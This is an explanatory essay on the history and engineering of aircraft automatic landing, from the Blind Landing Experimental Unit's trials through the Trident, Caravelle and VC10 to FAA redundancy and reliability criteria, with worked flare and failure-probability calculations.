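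To measure height, the unit developed a radio altimeter that could resolve differences of 2 feet near the ground. This type of altimeter transmits a signal whose frequency changes steadily. By the time the echo returns from the ground, the transmitter is at a slightly different frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies increases with height. At 50 feet the echo takes only about a tenth of a microsecond. The altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below, so its readings can be misleading over uneven ground before the runway, and it was most useful over the runway itself.

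### The sequence of an automatic landing

The Blind Landing Experimental Unit's *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), a briefing for newsreel companies, describes a complete landing. Ferrier (2024), in *Blind Faith*, a history of the work, adds the stage between the beam and the flare. Heights differed slightly between aircraft, but the order was this:

1. The pilot used the autopilot to bring the aircraft to a suitable starting point, then set the runway heading and engaged the approach equipment. The autopilot turned onto the runway's extended centreline and held a constant height.
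2. When the aircraft reached the glideslope, the pilot selected the descent and then "automatic landing". After that the pilot only monitored the instruments.
3. At about 300 feet a switch brought in the landing equipment, which changed over automatically from one source of guidance to the next.
4. At about 200 feet the autopilot stopped following the glideslope and held the aircraft's attitude and airspeed.
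5. Between about 70 and 50 feet the throttles began to close and the autopilot raised the nose for the flare.
6. At about 20 feet the autopilot removed the drift angle, so that the wheels pointed along the runway.
7. After touchdown the pilot disengaged the autopilot and steered with the help of an instrument.

The autopilot held the attitude in step 4 because reflections made the glideslope unreliable at that height, and following its bends could have been worse than ignoring it. An aircraft in a steady descent will continue that descent for a few seconds if its attitude and speed stay the same. At 140 knots on a 3-degree path, descending from 200 feet to 50 takes about 12 seconds.

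Any error present when the aircraft leaves the beam persists. If the aircraft is sinking 1 foot per second too fast at that moment, it reaches a height of 50 feet almost a second early and about 210 feet short of the intended point. The flare can correct the sink rate, but it can't recover the lost distance. The aircraft therefore had to be steady by the time it left the beam.

The drift angle in step 6 is how far the nose points into a crosswind, about 6 degrees at 140 knots with a 15-knot wind across the runway. Touching down with the wheels at that angle would put a sideways load on the landing gear, but if the autopilot straightened the nose too early, the wind would start to carry the aircraft off the centreline.

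The 1958 system left steering on the ground to the pilot. Later Tridents could also use the rudder to follow the localizer automatically after touchdown, and the pilot had a separate guidance display in case automatic steering failed.

### The flare

Taylor's flare law makes the descent rate proportional to the height:

H + k × (dH/dt) = 0

H is the height, dH/dt is its rate of change (negative in a descent) and k is a time constant. With k at 4.5 seconds, the aircraft should sink at 10 feet per second at a height of 45 feet, and at 2 feet per second at 9 feet. Its path is an exponential curve that flattens as it nears the runway.

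Followed exactly, the law would never bring the wheels onto the runway, because the descent rate would fade away along with the height. One solution is to aim slightly below the surface:

descent rate = (height + c) / k

Here c is the depth of the imaginary target. An aircraft at 140 knots on a 3-degree path descends at 12.4 feet per second. If it begins the flare at 50 feet and should touch down at 2 feet per second, the two conditions are:

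12.4 = (50 + c) / k

2 = c / k

Subtracting the second from the first gives 10.4 = 50 / k, so k is 4.8 seconds and c is 9.6 feet. The time to touchdown is:

k × ln(12.4 / 2) = 4.8 × 1.82 = about 9 seconds

| Seconds from the start | Height, feet | Descent rate, feet per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 30 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 8.8 | 0 | 2.0 |

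Without a flare, the aircraft would hit the runway after 4 seconds, having travelled about 950 feet. If it flares, it spends more than half the manoeuvre below 17 feet and, at constant speed, travels about 2,100 feet before touchdown.

This makes the landing point sensitive to small errors. If the altimeter reads 2 feet too low, the aircraft flares a little early and touches down at 1.6 feet per second instead of 2. Passengers would hardly notice the difference in speed, but the aircraft lands about 230 feet farther along the runway. Wind also affects the landing point. In a test in March 1958, a tailwind of 20 to 25 knots made a Canberra jet bomber float a long way before touching down.

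The unit analysed manual landings and found that pilots also followed roughly exponential paths, but with a time constant of only about 1.5 seconds, which Taylor called surprisingly short. For the same descent rates, such a flare starts at about 16 feet, takes less than 3 seconds, and begins with an upward acceleration of about a quarter of a g, compared with less than a tenth in the 9-second flare. With the altimeter, the unit got its best results at a time constant of about 4.5 seconds. A slower flare uses more runway but allows more time to correct an error, which probably mattered more to an autopilot that could not see the runway.

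### Two thousand landings with a single channel

The unit demonstrated the whole system in a small De Havilland Devon transport on 3 July 1950. It moved to the larger Varsity in 1954 and then to the Canberra. Easson, who worked at the unit from 1955 to 1958, describes the tuning in *The development of Automatic Landing*, a discussion on a pilots' forum. At first the Canberra tended to land on its nose wheel. By June 1958 it was touching down on its main wheels, and a landing that August was logged as "hands and feet off".

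In September 1956 a Canberra returning from tests crashed after an engine failure, killing the pilot, Les Coe, and the scientist in charge of the project, Joe Birkle. In another accident during the research, according to Ferrier, an Avro Anson landed so hard that its landing gear collapsed.

By October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. Its superintendent, Charnley (1959), reported in *Blind Landing* that the automatic system performed "much better" than pilots landing by hand, even though the system was tested in all weathers and the pilots landed in good visibility.

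Charnley thought safety and reliability were still the outstanding problem for airliners. The system had no backup components, and a test pilot was watching it. Two thousand landings are enough to measure how widely touchdown points vary, but they provide little evidence about whether failures would occur less than once in millions of landings, as airlines would want.

The best-known demonstration came in December 1962, when fog stopped almost everything in London. On the 4th, Pinkie Stark, one of the unit's pilots, flew a Varsity to Heathrow. Stark could only touch down and take off again, because the aircraft lacked the new instrument for steering along the runway and too few lights were visible to steer without it.

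The next night Flight Lieutenant C. Grogan flew there with the instrument fitted. In an account posted to *The development of Automatic Landing*, Grogan puts the visibility at 45 feet, less than half the distance between centreline lights. After touching down, Grogan saw no lights but could feel them bump under the nose wheel. Controllers using the airport radar had to talk the crew through a U-turn and back to the start of the runway. The officials invited to watch did not arrive because the fog had also stopped traffic.

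Grogan made four landings that night. They are good evidence that one channel could land an aircraft safely in almost no visibility, but they also exposed problems an autopilot could not solve, such as taxiing to the terminal and getting home from there. A few months later, Stewart complained in the Spectator article *Fog Landings for Airliners* that experiment had run far ahead of normal practice and that fog still had a "power of veto" over airline flights.

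### The Trident and the landing of June 1965

In 1959, BEA ordered an automatic landing system for its new three-engined jet, the Hawker Siddeley Trident. According to *Automatic Landing* (1964), the aircraft was meant from the start to land itself eventually. Ferrier explains that approval of the complete system would have taken longer than the airlines could accept, so they and the regulator agreed to introduce it in stages.

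The first stage was autoflare. The pilots followed the beams until they could see the runway, normally well above decision height. One of them then switched off the autopilot's roll control and steered by hand, while the autopilot kept controlling pitch and carried out the flare. If the flare went wrong, the pilot could disengage the autopilot completely and land visually. The airline could therefore test the flare on ordinary passenger flights.

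Next, the radio altimeter signalled the throttles to close during the flare. As the localizer signals became more accurate, crews could leave the roll control engaged for longer, and eventually until touchdown. The whole landing was then automatic, although no single step had been very large.

Sources disagree about which stage BEA had reached on 10 June 1965, when a Trident from Paris landed at Heathrow with passengers on board. 50SkyShades' *Why there was more to the HS Trident* calls it the first automated landing on a commercial flight. Ferrier calls it the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight and dates it to 6 October, probably by misreading 10/6 as month and day.

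*Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a trade journal's report from the time, calls it an autoflare landing and notes that the Air Registration Board, the British airworthiness authority, had approved the equipment for autoflare a week earlier, on 3 June. The journal reports 80 passengers, whereas 50SkyShades reports only 10. *The first autoland in commercial service?*, another forum discussion, adds that the weather was fair.

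The confusion may have started early. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1966), in the same journal, quoted the Board as calling the Trident the first aircraft to use "automatic control to touchdown" with paying passengers. That was true of pitch, but a reader could easily take it to mean the whole landing. Pan American later claimed the first landing on a scheduled passenger flight that was automatic in all three axes, made by its Boeing 727 at New York on 27 February 1967.

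### The Caravelle and Trident in fog

A French airliner, the Caravelle, was the first to land passengers in Category III weather. According to *Trident Autoland*, a forum discussion that collects dates from several sources, it had made 10,000 automatic approaches by the time it was certified in early 1967, about 3,500 of which continued to an automatic touchdown. The domestic airline Air Inter needed separate permission to use the equipment in fog, which the French authorities gave in November 1968. On 9 January 1969, one of its Caravelles flew from Lyon to Paris and landed in actual Category IIIa conditions.

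The Trident took longer:

| Date | Approval |
|---|---|
| June 1965 | Autoflare, with the pilot steering |
| February 1968 | Automatic landing in Category II |
| September 1968 | Category II with three channels working |
| May 1972 | Category IIIa |
| 1975 | Category IIIb, with a decision height of 12 feet and an RVR of 75 metres |

An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers 75 metres, about 250 feet, in roughly a second. The last approval came 25 years after the Devon showed that the method worked.

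The two aircraft relied on different things, so the three years between them do not show that the Caravelle was ahead. Contributors to both forum discussions describe the Caravelle's certified system as a single channel with the pilot as its backup, and one puts its decision height at 50 feet. By that account, the pilot had to see the runway at that height and then flared by hand while automatic systems helped with steering and thrust. Another contributor remembers the Caravelle using a fail-operational system at first, so the details are uncertain. The aircraft's gentle behaviour in the flare helped make such a low handover acceptable.

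The Trident's triplex system had three channels that checked one another, and it was meant to complete the landing after a failure without the pilot's help. By the measures of authority set out earlier, the Caravelle was the first to land in worse weather, but the Trident depended less on the pilot, which took more work to justify.

### The FAA's two weather limits

In the United States, the FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems* (1968) also treated service experience, and the confidence that came with it, as essential to lowering the limits. It let airlines land automatically in better weather to collect data for Category IIIa.

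The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1971) turned this idea into a programme. Once an airline had met the requirements for equipment, training and maintenance, it could land automatically with an RVR of 1,000 feet, about 4 seconds of travel at 140 knots. It could be approved for 700 feet, or 3 seconds, after at least six months and 100 successful landings in airline service with each type of aircraft. If failures occurred, the FAA decided whether the airline had to make more landings.

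Crews filled in a form for every attempt, including those they abandoned and those they could not begin because of faulty equipment. A record of landings alone would have left out most of the occasions when the system disconnected on the way down. A landing counted as successful if the aircraft touched down in the desired area and the pilot could keep it on the runway without unusual skill. The airline also had to document approaches spoiled by air traffic control or by interference with the beams, even though the autopilot had not failed.

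The FAA required less automation than the British system. It still let the pilot remove the drift angle and adjust power, and it accepted a backup in which the pilot landed by hand on instruments, if the guidance was good enough. Each captain had to demonstrate two approaches, one ending in an automatic landing and the other in a go-around from very low height, normally in a simulator. Captains had to repeat the demonstration at least once a year.

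A hundred landings could reveal frequent faults but not rare ones. Even if one landing in a hundred failed on average, an airline would have a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred without a failure. The programme was therefore more useful for finding poor maintenance, badly adjusted equipment and awkward airports than for proving the design was safe.

The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1973), a revision of the same guidance, helped fill that gap. It introduced monthly approach reports for Category IIIa, which the FAA still asks for in the first year after approval. The airline sorted its unsatisfactory approaches by airport and by individual aircraft to reveal any faulty beam or installation. Twice a year, it also compared components' actual failure rates with those the manufacturer had assumed in its safety analysis. If a component failed more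 often than assumed, the FAA office responsible for the design had to be told.

That comparison was probably the most valuable part. Nobody could observe enough landings to measure the chance of a disaster directly, but thousands of hours of ordinary flying could show whether the failure rates in the calculation were right.

### The service record

By 1980, according to Easson, Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service, Super VC10s 3,500 and Concordes nearly 1,500. The figures do not show how many were in fog, and many must have been in clear weather, when airlines used automatic landing to build up experience. BEA and its successor, British Airways, could land Tridents at Heathrow in thick fog while other airlines waited for it to clear.

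The landings were very consistent. A pilot quoted by 50SkyShades remembers two black marks on a Heathrow runway where all the Tridents touched down. According to pilots in *The development of Automatic Landing*, the RAF's Belfast freighter, which had a similar system, hit the same spot so often during trials that it cracked the runway, and engineers had to add some variation to the touchdown point. Ferrier links the early Tridents' occasional hard landings to fatigue cracks that inspectors found in some wing spars in the 1970s, but gives no inspection data to support this.

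Automatic landing was harder to develop for the VC10, a long-range jet that BOAC flew. Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* describes a programme that also began with autoflare and included more than 150 automatic touchdowns in its first phase. Then the third aircraft tested flared for too long and landed softly, well down the runway. It flew slightly differently from the first two, and the manufacturers had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate such differences. Landings by one or two carefully adjusted aircraft had not been good evidence of how the rest of the fleet would land.

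The revised system was accurate. It was approved for Category II in 1969, and test crews landed successfully in headwinds of 30 knots and crosswinds of 28 knots. But it kept disconnecting when nothing was seriously wrong. These "nuisance disconnects" happened because its cautious monitoring sometimes treated harmless differences between channels as faults. The Trident had the same problem early on, which its makers eventually solved.

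BOAC had asked its pilots to use the system in good weather to build up experience. *The development of Automatic Landing* reports that some resisted because they distrusted the equipment and wanted to practise landing by hand. Long-haul pilots made few landings, so using the system left them with even less practice.

Chris Mitchell, a BOAC radio engineer quoted in the same discussion, calculated the probability that every box in the system would keep working for four weeks, the average time it took to restore an aircraft to Category III standard after a defect. He found that at most one aircraft in the fleet would be ready, and only half the time. He expected the manufacturer to find a mistake, and its specialists found that he had left out the wiring and that the true figure was slightly worse.

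In 1973 British Airways, which was taking over from BOAC, decided to remove the equipment, partly because it was unreliable. Another reason was that BOAC flew to many places in Africa and Asia where fog was seldom a problem, so even a dependable system would have prevented few diversions.

### Why American airlines saw less need

The United States had the technology almost as early. In March 1965, three months before the Trident's autoflare landing, Aviation Week (1965) reported that Boeing expected an automatic landing system on the 707 and 720 to receive Category II certification within days.

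American officials had preferred to improve the pilot's view. One idea was to place small radio beacons along both sides of the runway and display its outline on a cockpit screen, so that the pilot could land by hand. The British unit had studied a similar system and concluded that it would increase the pilot's workload and provide too little information. In 1961 the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to Bedford, the unit's base, to try the automatic system. Ferrier writes that the trials convinced the FAA that automatic landing was workable and safe, although the agency kept developing its own idea for some time.

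American airlines had less to gain, mainly because of the weather. Very low visibility in North America often came with wind, blowing snow or rain. The early systems worked best in the calm air that produces European fog, and in a blizzard an airport might have to close anyway. Few US runways had suitable beams and lighting, and airports had little reason to install them while few aircraft could use them. In the 1970s and 1980s manufacturers offered the equipment as an option, but sold so little that the price stayed high.

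This affected British Airways when it ordered the Boeing 757 to replace its Tridents. A senior Boeing executive could not understand why the airline cared so much about Category III, since only two or three runways in North America could make full use of it. British Airways had 12 such runways on its domestic routes alone. At first, its new 757s needed better visibility to land than the Tridents being scrapped did.

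## 1960s to 1970s: redundancy in place of pilot rescue

By most accounts, the Caravelle relied on its pilot to take over if the autopilot failed just above the runway in fog. The Trident relied on spare equipment instead, so its servos no longer had to be weak enough for a pilot to overpower, as long as the healthy autopilot channels could contain a faulty one.

### Fail-passive and fail-operational

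The FAA's 1971 definition of a fail-passive autopilot covered any failure, or combination of failures, that the manufacturer had not shown to be extremely improbable. After such a failure there could be no hardover, no trim the pilot could not easily control and no interference with normal flying, and the crew had to get a warning. In 1977 the FAA narrowed the definition to single failures but tightened its flight-path requirements. The aircraft should not move significantly off its approach path or lose height below the glide path, and the autopilot should do nothing the pilot could not readily notice. These requirements covered slow drifts as well as hardovers. The FAA's current guidance still emphasizes the flight path and again covers combinations of failures.

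The 1971 and 1977 definitions both required a fail-operational system to have redundant equipment all the way to touchdown, with "no common failure modes". The two systems could be different, with one flying automatically and the other giving the pilot computed guidance to fly by hand. The current definition drops the phrase about common failures and requires the system to complete its task after any single component fails. A separate limit allows the whole system to be lost below 200 feet at most once in 10 million landings if the crew gets a warning, and at most once in a billion if it does not. A numerical limit is probably more realistic than a ban on common failure modes, because systems in the same aircraft always share something.

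For a fail-passive system, the FAA accepts an aircraft failure that forces a go-around below 100 feet in up to about one approach in 1,000. That limit is 10,000 times higher than the one for a fail-operational system failing completely with a warning, because the designer of a fail-passive system can count on the pilot.

### Alert height and decision height

A fail-operational landing can have an alert height instead of a decision height. In the 1970s the FAA put the alert height at 100 feet or lower, depending on the aircraft. If a required redundant part of the aircraft or ground equipment failed above that height, the crew went around. If it failed below, they let the landing continue on the remaining equipment, because only a few seconds were left in which something else could fail, and the aircraft might touch the runway anyway during a go-around from so low.

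A fail-passive landing needs a decision height, at which the pilot decides whether to continue based on what is visible. In 1977 the FAA allowed a decision height of 50 feet for aircraft up to about the size of a Boeing 727. At that height the pilot had to see enough to confirm that the autopilot was bringing the aircraft to the right part of the runway. If the pilot then lost that view, the pilot had to go around. An autopilot failure at any point also required a go-around, unless the pilot could see well enough to land safely by hand.

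Warnings differ for the same reason. A fail-passive autopilot must set off a light and a sound as soon as it disconnects, because the pilot has to act. In 1971 the FAA let designers of fail-operational systems suppress warnings below the alert height if the crew had nothing to do, since an alarm could only confuse them. The FAA now requires designers to suppress the alert when a system drops from fail-operational to fail-passive below that height, so a crew may land without knowing that a channel has failed.

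The same aircraft can be fail-operational on one day and fail-passive on another. Under the 1977 guidance, the crew could continue to a 50-foot decision height if a fail-operational system had lost a channel earlier in the flight. In the FAA's sample flight manual, the cockpit display shows "LAND 3" for fail-operational and "LAND 2" for fail-passive.

### One monitored autopilot

If an amplifier fails at 80 feet in fog and sends a full nose-down command to the elevator servo, a single autopilot needs a monitor to stop the command.

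Engineers from several companies described their solutions at an FAA symposium in Atlantic City in September 1963. Saul and Wilson (1963), in *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft*, covered the Douglas DC-9. If its single autopilot failed, a monitor would disconnect the servo before the elevator moved significantly. A fault in the monitor would also disconnect the autopilot. Douglas planned this equipment for approaches down to 100 feet, but a fail-passive landing system works the same way. If a fault occurs at 80 feet, the monitor disconnects the autopilot, and the aircraft stays in trim and close to its path. The pilot then has to land or go around.

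The British Aircraft Corporation's One-Eleven, a short-haul jet, had a simpler safeguard in its basic autopilot. Webber and Page explained that a limiter kept a pitch hardover to one extra g or less, while leaving the servo strong enough for accurate approaches. The limiter did not protect against a "slow over", in which the autopilot gradually drifts off. For automatic approaches to low altitudes, the designers wanted full monitoring in both pitch and roll.

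Good monitors are hard to build. R. W. Howard of Elliott, which made the VC10's autopilots, described three methods. Engineers can measure something directly, such as a voltage. They can check overall performance, such as whether a servo reaches its commanded position. Or they can compare a device with another doing the same job. Direct measurement works badly for a flare computer, because the correct output changes from moment to moment and the monitor would have to calculate it too. Howard's team therefore used a second computer for comparison. But when the two disagree, the comparison alone cannot show which is wrong.

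### Three channels and a vote

The Trident's designers added a third channel. According to W. H. McKinlay of Smiths, which made the autopilot, pitch and roll each had three servos driving a shared control linkage, and each servo had its own clutch and torque switch. If one channel failed and its servo pushed hard, the other two resisted, so the torque on the faulty servo rose until its switch disengaged it.

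If the faulty servo pushes with 30 pounds, the two healthy servos each have to push back with about 15 pounds to hold the elevator still. With the switches set at 20 pounds, only the faulty servo disengages. The elevator has barely moved, and the landing continues on two channels. If one of those fails as well, each servo pushes against the other with 30 pounds and both disengage. The system is then fail-passive.

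Each servo could fly the aircraft alone, so the three together could produce three times the torque needed, and another device had to limit the total to protect the linkage. McKinlay noted that in earlier automatic landing trials, some autopilots had used such high forces that pilots could not always override them. That would have been a serious objection in the 1950s, when pilot override was a main defence against a hardover. In the triplex system, the two working servos provided that defence instead.

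Smiths gave the rudder two channels instead of three, because it judged that losing automatic rudder control was unlikely to endanger the aircraft if it disengaged passively. The automatic throttle had protection against a hardover but no spare, because a pilot could control the speed by hand and follow an indication of when to close the throttles.

### Two monitored pairs

The VC10 had two complete autopilots, each with its own monitor. Within each autopilot, one chain of equipment, or lane, flew the aircraft while the other calculated what the first should be doing. If the amplifier fails at 80 feet, the two lanes disagree and their autopilot disconnects. The other autopilot, still monitored, takes over automatically. The system doesn't have to work out which lane was wrong, because it discards both. Concorde later used the same arrangement.

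A comparator that could fail unnoticed would have undermined this. Howard's comparator produced an alternating signal only while its two inputs agreed. That signal kept an amplifier oscillating, which held a pair of relays closed. A disagreement, a broken wire or a fault in the comparator stopped the oscillation and opened the relays. The engagement circuit had its own power supply, chosen so that current leaking from another circuit could not hold it closed.

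Such cautious monitoring also disconnects healthy equipment. Howard considered one nuisance disconnect every 50 hours acceptable for safety in a duplicated system, since the other autopilot would take over. But both autopilots fly through the same gusts, and a gust that disconnects one may well disconnect the other. To keep crews' confidence, the VC10 specification allowed only one nuisance disconnect per 1,000 hours in each monitored section. Nuisance disconnects did trouble the VC10 in service.

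### Pilots as the other channel

A second autopilot was expensive, especially for small airliners. Webber and Page estimated that all-weather landing equipment might add 3 or 4 percent to the price of a long-range jet but 9 or 10 percent to the price of a short-haul one. Using the pilots as the backup, as Douglas did, was cheaper because they were already on board.

A flight director computes steering commands and shows them as bars that the pilot follows by hand. The DC-9 had one for each pilot, and Saul and Wilson counted the two flight directors and the autopilot as three ways of controlling the aircraft. They added that the benefit of having three depended on how reliable the shared components were, how quickly someone recognized a failure, and how well the pilots could take over. The autopilot and copilot's instruments ran on one electrical supply and the captain's instruments on another,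 so a single electrical fault would not disable them all.

In 1971 the FAA included a version of this among four typical arrangements for fail-operational landings. The other three used two or three autopilots, one of them with a flight director built into each system. If the crew was the backup, the flight director had to compute the flare independently of the autopilot and guide a pilot of average skill to touchdowns as consistent as the autopilot's. In the FAA's example of a fault, the monitor disconnects the autopilot at 80 feet, and the pilot follows the flight director's bars to the runway. At least once a year, captains had to show in flight that they could use the manual system.

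Modern versions use a head-up display, a transparent screen that overlays guidance on the pilot's view ahead. The FAA warns that combining a fail-passive autopilot with a fail-passive display does not necessarily make a fail-operational system. The pilot may take over too slowly, or the autopilot and display may use the same faulty sensor. Manufacturers must therefore test the takeover with suitable reaction delays. They test it with no outside view, a clear view, and a view that conflicts with the instruments. The autopilot and display must also each be reliable on their own.

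### How much redundancy helps

Redundancy works well near the ground partly because it is needed so briefly. The FAA calculates failure probabilities over an exposure time, which runs from 200 feet to touchdown for a fail-operational system and from 100 feet for a fail-passive one. At 140 knots, with the nine-second flare calculated earlier, those exposure times are about 21 and 13 seconds.

As an illustration, take a channel that fails on average once per 1,000 hours and an exposure of 20 seconds. The chance that it fails during a landing is:

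p = (20 / 3,600) × (1 / 1,000) = 5.6 in a million

A triplex system loses the landing if any two of its three channels fail. A VC10-style system loses it if at least one lane fails in each pair. If all the failures are independent, the results are:

| Design | Formula | Chance of losing the automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | p | 5.6 in a million |
| Three voting channels | 3p² | 9 in 100 billion |
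| Two monitored pairs | (2p)² | 12 in 100 billion |

The two British designs are nearly equally reliable, and both are tens of thousands of times more reliable than a single channel. A single channel easily meets the FAA's fail-passive limit of one in 1,000, but its chance of failure would be 56 times the limit for losing a fail-operational system with a warning.

These results change completely if some failures have a common cause. Suppose 1 percent of a channel's failures come from something that disables all three together, such as a fault in a shared power supply:

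0.01 × p = 6 in 100 million

That is about 600 times the risk from two channels failing independently. Common causes would remain the larger risk unless they accounted for fewer than one channel failure in 60,000. A fourth channel would not reduce the common-cause risk. If every component failed a tenth as often, the independent risk would be 100 times smaller, but the common-cause risk would be only ten times smaller.

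The short exposure time also helps only if all the channels are working when it begins. A simpler aircraft might have one autopilot and one spare, each failing once per 1,000 hours, and mechanics might test the spare every 100 hours. If nothing else reveals a fault, the spare will be out of order about 5 percent of the time. The chance of having neither autopilot at touchdown is then about 3 in 10 million. If the crew knew that both were working at 200 feet, the chance would be only 3 in 100 billion.

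The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to address hidden faults that may exist before the exposure time starts. Howard tried to make such faults noticeable. In the VC10's pitch controller, for example, the contacts of a small switch might weld together without any immediate effect. The designers arranged the circuit so that, if this happened, the pitch wheel would not work the next time the pilot engaged the autopilot, and the pilot would report it.

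### Separating the channels

Comparing two autopilot lanes with each other made the safety analysis manageable. Howard thought engineers could not, in practice, examine every way every component could fail. With the comparison in place, they could concentrate on single faults that might affect both lanes. Such a fault was acceptable if it was certain to disconnect the autopilot.

Much of the work went into keeping the redundant systems physically separate. The VC10's lanes had separate power supplies and, with one exception, separate connectors. An insulating barrier ran between their wires where they shared a duct. The airspeed sensors took air from different openings, so that ice or an insect could not block both. On the One-Eleven, each of the two automatic systems planned for full automatic landing would have its own generator, and the two pitch servos drove separate elevator cables.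 Smiths rewired a Comet test aircraft with three electrical systems that had no connections between them, because a severe fault in one could otherwise send a damaging surge into the others.

The designers kept some connections because they were useful. The triplex channels exchanged signals to even out small differences between sensors, which would otherwise make the three servos push against one another. A fault could spread between channels through these exchanges, so a team at Smiths analysed the possible paths throughout the design. Each VC10 autopilot had only one set of gyroscopes to measure rotation rates in roll and pitch. A failure there could at worst make the ride less comfortable, so Howard thought duplicates were not justified. But when only the controlling lane received the signal, the two lanes could differ enough in some conditions to disconnect the autopilot, so the designers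 sent it to both lanes.

Separate wiring does not protect against a mistake in the design, such as the F-16's oversensitive roll control. Digital systems made this a bigger concern, because every copy of a program contains the same errors. Using different software in different computers, as Airbus did on the A320, helps only partly, because separate teams can program the same mistake if it is in the specification they were given.

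Other common causes are outside the aircraft. In 1971 the FAA required the ILS transmitters for Category IIIa landings to have backups that made a total loss of guidance extremely improbable. Backup transmitters cannot help if another aircraft near the antennas bends the beam. All the receivers on board would pick up the same bend, and the autopilot channels would all follow it.

Radio altimeters have the same limitation. In one of the terrain profiles the FAA now asks manufacturers to examine, the ground rises 20 feet at a sea wall about 200 feet before the runway threshold. Over the water, three perfect altimeters would all read 20 feet more than the aircraft's height above the runway. Voting would not detect this error because the altimeters agree, so the flare law has to handle the sudden 20-foot drop in the readings at the wall.

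### Once in 1.25 billion landings

In 1966, Time's *Safety in the Air* reported that a British automatic landing system would, in theory, fail only once in 1.25 billion landings. This was probably the Trident's triplex system. The article did not explain how the figure was calculated or what counted as a failure.

Three independent channels could easily reach that figure. With 20 seconds of exposure, each could fail as often as once every 340 hours. If each failed once per 1,000 hours, the system would lose one landing in about 11 billion attempts, nearly nine times better than the claim. But if 1 percent of those channel failures had a common cause, it would lose one landing in 18 million attempts, about 70 times worse than the claim. To match the claim at that failure rate, common causes could account for no more than about one channel failure in 8,000.

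Airline service could not have confirmed that such a small share of failures had a common cause. McKinlay expected two years of service with 25 to 50 aircraft to provide enough data to check the assumed failure rates. At 2,000 hours a year each, 50 aircraft would fly 200,000 hours in two years and have about 200 failures in each channel, enough to estimate how often a channel fails. But if only one failure in 8,000 had a common cause, the fleet would have a common-cause failure about once every 8 million hours.

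The claim is therefore believable as an estimate of the risk from unrelated faults, but not of the total risk that an automatic landing would go wrong. Webber and Page gave a less demanding target for the One-Eleven of no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings. The triplex system in the example would meet that target even if 1 percent of its failures were shared between channels, though a bent radio beam or a shared design error would add to the risk.

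## 1960s to today: proving that a landing system is safe enough

The One-Eleven's target of no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings was also the one Britain's Air Registration Board set for automatic landing. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each landing four times a day, would take about 137 years to make that many landings. Manufacturers therefore needed evidence other than a record of safe landings to persuade the Board.

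### A target of one in ten million

Earlier rules relied more on judgement than on numbers. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-press article, quotes a US rule that no "probable malfunction" should disable a system needed for controlled flight or a safe landing. The rule put no figure on "probable". According to the article, automatic landing changed this in the early 1960s, because the equipment was much more complex than earlier equipment and not obviously safe.

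R. W. Howard, the Elliott engineer who described the VC10's monitoring, gave the Board a paper with G. S. Bishop in March 1960 on how reliable landing equipment had to be. Howard (1992) cites it in *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*. Besides setting numerical limits, the FAA now requires an automatic landing to be at least as safe as an ordinary landing by eye.

The Board was slow to turn its target into formal rules. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, explained that the requirements were still in technical notes and working drafts, since the Board did not want to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation. This probably helped manufacturers with competing designs, because three voting channels and two monitored pairs could both meet a numerical target, whereas a rule written around one might have excluded the other.

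A single target is hard to use until someone divides it among the possible causes of an accident. The clearest account of such a division covers all of an aircraft's systems, not just landing. *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, quotes the official reasoning:

1. Aircraft systems caused about 10 percent of serious accidents. New designs should do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million flight hours.
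2. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together.
3. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic.
4. Dividing the total by 100 gave each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

This is where the FAA's figure for "extremely improbable" comes from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system at this limit would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each of the 100 possible failures were at the limit, the same fleet could expect about ten accidents.

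### Limits on the touchdown

An automatic landing can also go wrong when nothing has failed, for example if a gust carries a healthy aircraft too far down the runway. The FAA sets separate limits for this:

| Event | Highest probability per landing |
|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 feet past the threshold | one in a million |
| Touchdown more than 2,700 feet past the threshold | one in a million |
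| Outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline | one in a million |
| Descent rate that puts the structure at its limit load | one in a million |
| Bank angle that creates a hazard, such as a wing or engine touching the ground | one in ten million |

The limit load is the greatest load the structure is expected to experience in service. The 3,000-foot limit given earlier for a safe landing applies after a fault, so a system without a fault has to meet a slightly stricter standard.

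A design that only just met all five limits would break one of them about four times in a million landings, roughly 41 times as often as the British target allows fatal accidents. The two standards are compatible only if most landings that break a limit do little harm. That is plausible for a touchdown at 2,750 feet, which usually leaves room to stop. The sideways limit has less margin, because wheels 70 feet from the centreline are only 5 feet from the edge of a 150-foot runway.

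Engineers describe the scatter of touchdown points by its standard deviation. If the points follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. Only one in a million falls more than 4.75 standard deviations beyond it in a given direction. With the average in the middle of the permitted zone:

centre = (200 + 2,700) / 2 = 1,450 feet

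distance to either limit = 1,250 feet

largest standard deviation = 1,250 / 4.75 = about 263 feet

Touchdowns must scatter less if their average is away from the centre of the permitted zone. If the nine-second flare worked out earlier began 50 feet above the threshold, it would end about 2,100 feet along the runway. An average touchdown there would be only 600 feet from the far limit, so the standard deviation would have to be below about 126 feet.

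The sideways limit is tighter still. If an aircraft's outer wheels are 15 feet from its centreline, the aircraft can be at most 55 feet off the runway's centreline. The permitted one-in-a-million chance of exceeding that limit covers both sides together, so 55 feet must be at least 4.89 standard deviations, and the standard deviation can be at most about 11 feet. Half of Taylor's 1945 approaches should have stayed within 16 yards, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 71 feet.

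### What landings alone can prove

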